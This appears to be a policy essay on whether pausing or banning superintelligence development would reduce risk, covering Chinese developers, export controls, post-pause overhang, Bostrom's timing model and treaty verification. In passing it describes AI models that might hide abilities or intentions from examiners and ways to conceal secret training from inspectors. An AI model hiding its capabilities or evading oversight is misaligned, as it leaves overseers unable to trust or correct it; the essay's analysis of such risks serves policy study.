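Most of the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, even when the models are very capable, and this is their clearest practical difference from the leading American developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world soon after its launch in July 2026, according to The Korea Times. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, less than two weeks after the launch.

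A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Toner (2026) said in Senate testimony that the leading American companies do this with mixed success. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, and anyone with enough skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Mozilla, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

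Open weights also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Publishing weights matters to the danger of losing control of a superintelligence mainly because a dangerous system could not be recalled once its weights were public. A Chinese company might stop publishing weights before it built such a system. Alibaba did not publish those of its newest flagship model, Qwen 4.

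China already regulates AI services more tightly than the United States in some respects. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must assess the security of public chatbots and register them with the government before launch. Most of the required tests concern what a chatbot says, including on politics. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not cover internal use, where recursive self-improvement would probably begin. A government framework from September 2025 lists loss of control over AI among the risks, but it is not binding.

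Chinese officials describe AI as dangerous but want to develop it faster. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political system, and cited the hacking abilities of Claude and GPT. Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026) reports these warnings along with calls from top leaders to accelerate AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Beijing agreed later that month to set up a channel with Washington for AI incidents. A government so concerned with political control has a strong motive to prevent the creation of a system it cannot control. But Chen's main fear was that China's enemies would misuse AI, and people with that fear often conclude that they need better AI themselves.

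This evidence supports the claim that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish better safety plans than their Chinese rivals, but it does not show how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe. It also does not support treating American developers as one cautious group, since the public record gives little reason to prefer Meta to DeepSeek.

Competition could also change how the successors behave. The racing model described earlier predicts that developers take fewer precautions when they are close in capability. Chinese developers are close in capability and already in a price war, and Bloomberg Intelligence says the country's AI industry may remain unprofitable until 2030. With American companies gone, they would be racing for first place rather than to catch up. But they would all answer to one government, which could slow them down together more easily than Congress can slow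 down foreign companies.

### Whether people, money and chips would relocate

Researchers have so far preferred to stay in the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, have less compute for experiments, and employ far fewer people. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Epoch AI finds a smaller pay gap for junior researchers, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

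A ban would remove some of the reasons AI researchers stay in the United States. Those who came to work on the best models could no longer do so, and companies might not keep paying frontier salaries once the work was banned. People of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States, and many of them could go home without learning a new language or applying for a visa. If even a tenth of them left, Chinese laboratories would gain experienced people who know which American methods worked. The study of 100 researchers cannot show how many would leave, because none of them faced a ban.

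The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89%. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work. Over a long ban, Chinese developers could benefit more from graduates who never left China than from Americans who moved there.

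Congress could try to keep AI researchers from joining foreign developers with rules that apply to Americans abroad. Export rules from October 2022 require Americans, including permanent residents, to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China. Foreign companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML quickly told their American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A similar rule for frontier AI would deter many Americans from joining a Chinese laboratory, but it would not cover foreign nationals who had left the United States. Officials would also struggle to detect advice given over a private call, whereas chipmaking is easier to police because engineers must visit a factory.

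Money is less mobile than people in this case. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in Stanford's latest annual figures, compared with $12.4 billion in China. Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop AI systems with more than 10^25 training operations, the same threshold as the pause in the September bill. Investors could still back developers in Britain, France or the Gulf states. Companies have already spent much of the existing capital on data centres in the United States, so it cannot move. The owners could use those buildings for permitted AI services, which most would find more profitable than trying to export the chips.

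China might not need American investors, since its government could pay for a large programme itself. Its main problem is a lack of advanced chips and memory, which money would not solve. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and its companies have plenty of talented staff, but Qian argues that neither can make up for the missing hardware.

### What chip export controls have done

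The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. This probably both slowed Chinese developers, as supporters say, and pushed them to use chips more efficiently, as critics say.

DeepSeek is the critics' best example. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with 4 × 10^24 operations, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for its comparable o1. Chip shortages give a company a reason to try risky methods that save compute, and have encouraged Chinese developers to use domestic chips. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Zhipu trained its GLM-5 model entirely on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

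More efficient methods have not ended Chinese developers' shortage of advanced chips. In November 2026 Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to these chips, although it had already shown that it could train models on Huawei's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Huawei also struggles to obtain fast memory, and has used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips. American companies can adopt the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish, so these methods do not necessarily narrow the gap.

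The controls seem to work best where officials enforce them. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes China's shortage of compute as large and growing. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese developers have an interest in arguing that they need more support, but Tom's Hardware also expects the gap to grow, perhaps to nine months, if American companies block distillation.

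No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and American policy has changed too often to provide a clean test. Officials approved large sales in 2026 and then moved to close the rental loophole in November. Lau and colleagues report that Congress is considering the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or renting them remotely. A ban on superintelligence would need similar controls for as long as it lasted. Over a decade or more, Chinese companies would have time to build competitive chips, and the controls would give them a guaranteed domestic market.

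### How likely a successor would be to succeed

In the break-even example, a ban that stops the cautious developer lowers the risk only if q, the remaining developer's chance of success, is low enough. For a ban on all American developers, q is mainly the chance that a Chinese company builds superintelligence while the ban lasts. That chance depends on how long American companies would have needed to build it and how fast Chinese companies could work without them.

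Suppose American developers are two years from superintelligence and Chinese developers are six months behind them. If the American developers halt, the Chinese developers spend six months catching up, helped by existing American models. They must then make the remaining two years of progress on their own.

| Chinese speed after catching up, compared with the American speed before the halt | Time from the halt to superintelligence |
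|---|---|
| The same | 2.5 years |
| Half | 4.5 years |
| A quarter | 8.5 years |

Development could plausibly slow a lot because of the shortage of chips and the loss of models to copy. If export controls held, q over a three-year ban might reasonably be 20% to 60%. If chips and researchers flowed to China instead, it could be higher. Over ten years, q would probably exceed 80% unless China also restricted its developers. These figures are judgements based on the evidence above, and would change if superintelligence were much nearer or further away.

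The break-even value of q depends on how much riskier the successor is. If an American company would have a 90% chance of being first without a ban, and Chinese developers are three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the ban helps only when q is below 40%. The threshold rises to 55% if they are twice as likely, and to 82% if they are 25% more likely. A three-year ban with firm export controls could therefore help in all three cases or only in the third, depending on where q fell in its range. A ten-year ban would probably not help in the first two cases unless safety researchers made good use of the time or other countries joined.

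If only one American company halted, q would be close to 100%, because other American developers are at most a few months behind and have the same access to chips. The halt would therefore have little chance of preventing superintelligence. Whether it raised the risk would depend on which company took the lead. Judging by the grades in FLI's index, which American company leads could matter as much as which country does.

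The largest uncertainty about a national ban is how the Chinese government would react. It could treat the halt as an opportunity and put most of the country's compute into one project, which would raise q above any estimate based on today's separate companies. It could also decide that it no longer needed to hurry. Past lags between models cannot show which it would choose, because American companies were ahead and still developing new models throughout the years measured.

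## What happens when a pause ends?

Even a pause that stopped every developer could raise the risk of catastrophe if AI improved too suddenly afterwards. Most proposals would forbid large training runs but let chipmakers and researchers carry on. Data centre owners would keep installing new chips to run existing models, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more from each computing operation. When the pause ended, a developer could use all the new chips and ideas in a single training run. The unused potential that builds up during a pause is known as an overhang.

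### How large the jump could be

Suppose that during a pause of *T* years, the world's AI computing power grows by a factor of *h* each year, and better methods make each operation *a* times as useful each year. The first training run after the pause could then be (*h* × *a*)^*T* times as large as the last one before it, measured in effective compute, which is the amount of computing the old methods would have needed for the same result. This assumes that the developer uses the same share of the world's chips as before.

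According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. When sales grow steadily, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, so h is about 2.5. For methods, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, so a is about 2.8. That estimate uses older data, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar figure of about 3. The jump is therefore by a factor of about 7 after a one-year pause and 343 after three years.

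For comparison, Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Including gains from better methods, effective compute has grown about 14-fold a year. A 343-fold jump equals about 2.2 years of that growth, and a 7-fold jump equals about nine months. AI would still be less advanced than it would have been without a pause, but it would make that progress all at once.

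A cap on chip production would shrink the jump. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from the past year make up 60% of the stock. Holding yearly output at the past year's level would make the stock 2.8 times as large after three years, instead of 15.6 times. A cap on the number of chips would allow more growth, because chips would keep improving. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that they would improve about 1.35-fold a year.

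| Limit on chips during the pause | Jump after one year | Jump after three years | Three-year jump, in years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 times | 343 times | 2.2 |
| Constant number of chips made each year | 5 times | 96 times | 1.7 |
| Constant computing power made each year | 4.5 times | 61 times | 1.6 |
| No new chips | 2.8 times | 22 times | 1.2 |

Within the United States, the data centre moratorium that Sanders proposed in March would come close to the last row. Even then the jump would be large, because researchers would still have new ideas.

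The least certain number in the calculation is how fast those ideas improve efficiency. Epoch AI's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, puts the three-year jump without a chip cap between about 90 and 2,300 times. A pause might also slow that improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5 times a year. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. Researchers confined to small runs might struggle to find more such methods. If efficiency improved only 1.5 times a year, the three-year jump would be about 55 times. But methods they already had would work better in the first large run, which would restore part of the jump.

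Automated research could make the jump after a pause larger. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, records its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. If AI agents kept improving methods during a pause and doubled *a* to 5.6, the three-year jump would be about 2,700-fold, as much as three years of progress at the earlier pace. The pause would then have postponed the progress without reducing it. This is a reason to restrict automated AI research as well as large training runs, as Casar's narrower bill might.

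### Why money might limit the jump

Some participants in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI replied that developers run out of money before they run out of chips. A developer whose budget had not grown would gain only from cheaper chips and better methods. Belrose, another participant, cited figures showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, the three-year jump would be about 50 times, nearly all of it from better methods. Limited budgets are therefore a reason to worry much less about chips, but no less about better methods.

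Budgets might also grow during a pause. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is quadrupling each year. A company could keep selling its existing models, save what it would have spent on training, and raise more money as the pause neared its end. It could also buy a larger share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that leading developers leave much of the supply to others. The jump could then be larger than the formula predicts.

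### Why a sudden jump could be dangerous

Belrose objects to overhang on the grounds that safety depends on trial and error. Developers release a model, see how it misbehaves, correct it and apply what they learned to the next one. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, they can also use well-tested older models to help check new ones. After a large jump, the older models might be too weak to help, and the new one might have abilities no one has studied. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps.

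MIRI's leaders also fear that people will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, but they disagree with Belrose about whether gradual progress would avoid this. In 2023 Belrose expected progress to be gradual unless a pause interrupted it, which is harder to assume now. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks that models can finish grows about tenfold a year. Developers have only a few months to learn from each generation of models, and recursive self-improvement could leave them less. The choice may be between a pause that ends in one large jump after years of study and several quick jumps with little study between them.

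Even when a training run uses far more compute than earlier ones, the developer can stop it partway to test the model. This helps only if the developer is willing to stop and the model cannot yet hide what it can do.

### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that governments might never lift a pause. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett thought an AI pause would be especially hard to lift if developers first had to prove their systems safe, since a system might hide its intentions even under close examination.

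Barnett argued that overhang could itself keep a pause going. Each year of delay would make the eventual jump larger, so officials who feared the jump would have more reason to extend the pause. Fear of an overhang could therefore make a pause permanent, even though a pause that never ends can't release one. Bostrom adds that the people who decide might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and that their successors might postpone again when the new end date arrived. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single company, government or international body controlled the timing.

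People who think superintelligence would kill everyone want a pause to last until someone solves the problem. The possibility that a pause could last indefinitely is a more serious worry for people who want a short one. The Sanders–Casar bill gives them little assurance, because neither of its conditions for ending the pause has a deadline. Congress could add an expiry date and require a new vote to extend the pause, but developers would then know when they could start their large runs, whether or not safety researchers were ready.

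### Ending a pause in stages

A regulator could avoid a jump in capability by raising the permitted size of training runs step by step. The first limit would have to be lower than the largest run before the pause, because after three years of better methods, a run with 1/22 of that compute would produce an equally capable model.

The steps could take a long time. Suppose the regulator let effective compute grow 14-fold a year, the recent pace. Chips and methods would keep improving by a combined factor of 7 a year, so the gap between what was legal and what was possible would only halve each year. Closing it would take nearly three years after a one-year pause, and more than eight after a three-year pause. If chipmakers made no new chips during the pause or the steps that followed, the steps after a three-year pause would take less than two years.

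Belrose objected that any phase-out would make the compute available for legal training grow faster than it would have without a pause. A quick phase-out would do this, but a regulator willing to keep limits for years could avoid it. The licensing scheme in the September bill could enforce such limits.

A pause between rivals might not last that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. After two years of growth in compute, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months.

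That is much shorter than the pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than Epoch AI's figure for chip sales. With slower growth, or a cap on chips, the agreement could last longer.

### What the time would buy

A pause reduces the total risk only if safety research makes enough progress while it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) represents the risk as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). During a pause, existing AI models still carry a hazard of w per month, while safety research shrinks all later hazard at a rate of m per month. The pause helps when m × R is greater than w,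 where R is the total hazard still to come.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 0.5 (a 39% chance of catastrophe) and that existing models add 0.01 a month. Research must then reduce later hazard by at least 2% a month to make a pause worthwhile. If the reduction is 8.6% a month, the rate in Gan's model, a one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. If research doesn't reduce the hazard at all, the same pause raises the chance to 46%. The calculation assumes that development later resumes at its old pace, so overhang would make the pause less useful than calculated here.

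No one has measured m for superintelligence. It depends partly on whether researchers can make progress without newer models, since a pause would stop developers from building more advanced ones. Researchers could at least study real misbehaviour in today's models.

An Anthropic study from August 2026 suggests that some safety research does not need to be done on the newest models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do alignment research on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

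Capable models matter more for doing such work than as subjects of it. A pause that left existing models in use would allow this automated research to continue, while the precursor clause in the September bill could make those models unavailable. But the study dealt with faults that people already knew how to measure, so it does not show that the same methods would work on a model able to hide a fault, which is the case that most worries supporters of a ban.

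If some discoveries do require more advanced models, the timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post summarizing the 2023 debate, uses the term "surgical pause" for a halt just before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers would then have the most informative models that were still safe to study. But that moment is hard to identify, and capabilities are improving so fast that a pause mistimed by a few months could begin after AI has become dangerous.

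### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom also favours a late pause, but weighs it against the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. His model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more years on average when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

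The fuller model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The cost of delay is that people keep dying of ordinary causes, and some versions also count the better quality of life they would miss. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the current yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400). The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

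or zero if that is negative. With a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. The risk at launch would still be about 19%, because by then another year of waiting would cost more expected years of life than it saved. The table gives some of Bostrom's other results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
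| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is longest when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If the risk falls fast, people soon have most of the benefit of waiting, and if it never falls, waiting gains them nothing. Some results are sensitive to how much people value the distant future. For example, when Bostrom counts each later year of life as worth 3% less than the one before, the best choice under a constant 50% risk changes from launching at once to never launching.

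In another version, safety research speeds up once human-level AI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause at that stage is often about four to 15 months, though it can exceed six years when the risk is very high. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause by using up its own lead, because the pause then ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He acknowledges that current leads last only a few months.

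Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives and friends, but only for those already alive.

Another problem is that the model adds up expected years of life, so a 50% chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of half of all people, although humanity could recover only from the second. Bostrom notes that when he also counted future generations, in a 2003 paper, he found that very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction. He also says that the results do not by themselves support any particular policy. Even if only people alive today count, the best choice in the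 model can be to wait. If the risk is 20% and research could halve it each year, the best delay is more than two and a half years.

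## Could an international ban or slowdown be verified?

The argument that restrictions backfire would lose most of its force if a limit bound every capable developer, because the restricted work could not move elsewhere. In the break-even example, a national ban helped only if a foreign developer's chance of success was low enough, below 40% in one case. Under a worldwide ban, that threshold would apply to the chance that someone cheats and succeeds before other countries notice and stop them. Inspectors could miss some violations and still keep that chance below 40%, but they would also have to be good enough to persuade governments to sign, because a country that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to stop.

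*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on whether countries can tell if others are complying. Inspectors have to confirm compliance without exposing a country's secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report, points out that a scheme suited to traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets. AI data centres hold valuable model weights and customers' data, and some do military work. Harack and colleagues found workable approaches even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics.

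### What MIRI's draft treaty would require

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed treaty text in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, regardless of how broad its abilities are. No one could safely test for that, so any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

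| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden, unless officials exempt it (for medical technology or self-driving cars, for example) |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Forbidden |

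Countries would also have to declare and monitor every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher chose that size because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, and keep running existing models. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into monitored buildings and use them remotely.

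Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither the chips nor the machines that make them. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, complicates this because many governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher notes that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and suggests a similar one for AI.

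The draft goes further than most arms treaties by restricting research. It would bar scientists from looking for ways to train general models with much less compute, spread training across many sites, or build better AI chips. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could keep track of that many people, but millions of others have basic AI skills, and a new idea could come from one of them.

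An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, each with a veto. If the council suspected a hidden site, it could demand entry within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. In that time, the site's operators could not remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but they could delete files. The unanimity rule is a larger weakness, because every council member must approve each inspection and the United States or China could therefore block one on its own territory. Both countries would still receive all the treaty's monitoring data and could use their own satellites and spies, and a refusal would arouse suspicion.

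Punishment would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, countries could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would first have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

These threats are credible against a small country, but much less so against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. There might also be little time to carry them out. At the speeds Scher assumes, a country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days, and sanctions usually take months to work. Scher and his colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips instead, which might give other countries a decade or more to react, but decided against it because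 people would lose the AI services they already use.

### How inspectors could check compliance

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for an international agreement and divides the work into three tasks: stopping misuse of the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. The paper predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail first.

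New chips are fairly easy to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A registry that started at these companies could track each chip to its buyer, even if the chips were housed in small buildings.

It would do less about the chips already in circulation. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but have matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Even 1% of the world's stock, about 200,000 chips, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days if the chips were as fast as H100s and sat in one place.

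Satellites can search for data centres without a government's permission. They can reliably find those with at least about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. When the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images, it recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

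| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When Scher expects officials to have registered it | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large site with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
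| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

Electricity records help identify large data centres, which draw steady power day and night, unlike most offices. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Scher suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure no one has secretly turned it into a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if a government actively hid it. They also caution that their lower limit for satellite detection comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

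Inspectors inside a building can recognise an AI cluster at a glance. Nuclear inspectors already combine visits with remote equipment, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place worldwide. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI. The agency also checks the design of nuclear plants, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes doing the same for data centres, to rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

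Governments may not let foreign inspectors in. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the arms treaties of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spying. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests protecting trade secrets by letting inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering. More access would give better evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many of the ideal technical checks do not exist yet, but think that physical inspections can often replace them.

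A power meter might reveal whether a rack of chips is training a new model or running an old one, which a person can't tell by looking. When thousands of chips train a model together, they usually calculate in step and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips that answer users' questions don't share such a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), researchers hid training inside a declared workload of answering questions, and a meter outside the chips could still detect it. Their best method of evasion was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. The result applies only to training in which the chips work in step, at a site that inspectors already know about.

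Chipmakers could also build checks into the chips. A chip could reveal its rough location by how quickly it answered a signal, or shut down unless an authority renewed its licence. Scher cites an estimate that versions able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Today's chips would need new software, which their owners could decline to install. Harack and colleagues think that research and policy work now could make future checks cheaper and reduce the security concerns. Until such chips exist, Scher would keep inspectors on site, or switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

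Inspectors can use training records to test what a developer says about a declared training run, but not to detect a run that no one declared. The developer would hand over its code and data and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the work and compare the results. If 5% of the declared work was false, checking 60 random pieces would expose it 95% of the time. If only 1% was false, the same check would succeed 45% of the time. Inspectors can also use the records to spot implausible claims, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

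Whistleblowers can expose a secret project of any size. Scher's draft would override confidentiality agreements, offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within the year, and one with 20 people an 18% chance. A government could lower these odds by choosing loyal staff. Automating research could lower them further, because the project would need fewer people.

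### Why a compute limit weakens over time

Research that reduces the compute needed to train AI also makes cheating easier to hide. At the rate of progress Scher assumes, the limits on the size of training runs and unmonitored clusters would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep the same models from being trained.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could train an equally capable model with fewer chips, without training for longer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found the slower rate of progress for small training runs. Restrictions on research might slow progress to about that rate.

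| Chips needed | If the compute needed falls to a third each year | If efficiency improves 1.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about the limit for satellites) | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 16 (the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters) | 8 years | 21.6 years |

This is why Scher wants to restrict research, while acknowledging that this is normally a bad idea. Without those restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher thinks governments should not monitor those even if they could. A single discovery on the scale of the transformer could also bring two years of progress at once.

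Developers are also learning to train one model at several sites. Training normally requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so companies put them in the same building. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately and share results less often. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), researchers trained across distant data centres at about the same speed as in one place, while a standard method was more than ten times slower. They did this for an ordinary commercial reason, to use spare chips in different regions.

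Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that distributed training leaves a gap in the MIRI draft's cluster limit, and recommends closing it with chip registries, memory limits and whistleblower protection. The draft would forbid further research on distributed training methods, but it cannot withdraw those already published. Registries and whistleblowers work better than satellites here because neither relies on spotting a large building.

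AI chips usually last only a few years, so if inspectors tracked all new ones, a hidden stock would wear out and its owner could not easily replace it. For the next few years, the United States and China could probably detect most attempts to train a frontier model in secret, if each let in the other's inspectors. Over a decade or more, their ability to do so would depend mainly on whether they could hold back research into more efficient training, which is the part of the treaty that inspectors can check least well.

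### A treaty that waits for a trigger

Governments unwilling to stop AI development now might agree to stop it later. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a treaty under which development above a compute threshold would need strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and company practices, and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. Countries would give up little by signing, because development could continue until the auditors found an unacceptable risk.

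A treaty can also be written to take effect only once enough countries have joined. That would address the fear of displacement, since no country would have to stop while its rivals carried on. But a single holdout could keep the treaty from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it is still not in force.

The main objection to waiting for a danger threshold is that officials may recognise it too late. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and a company or government that was ahead would have a strong incentive to dispute an alarming test result. Scher argues for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. If thieves copied the model's weights, pausing training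 would not remove the danger.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

A limit on recursive self-improvement, one of the agreements Amodei has suggested, would let countries keep developing AI while slowing the process that worries them most. They might agree on a minimum wait before a new model could help build its successor, or cap the share of compute that AI agents could use for AI research. Each country would keep its models and its position relative to the others, so this should be easier to negotiate than a halt.

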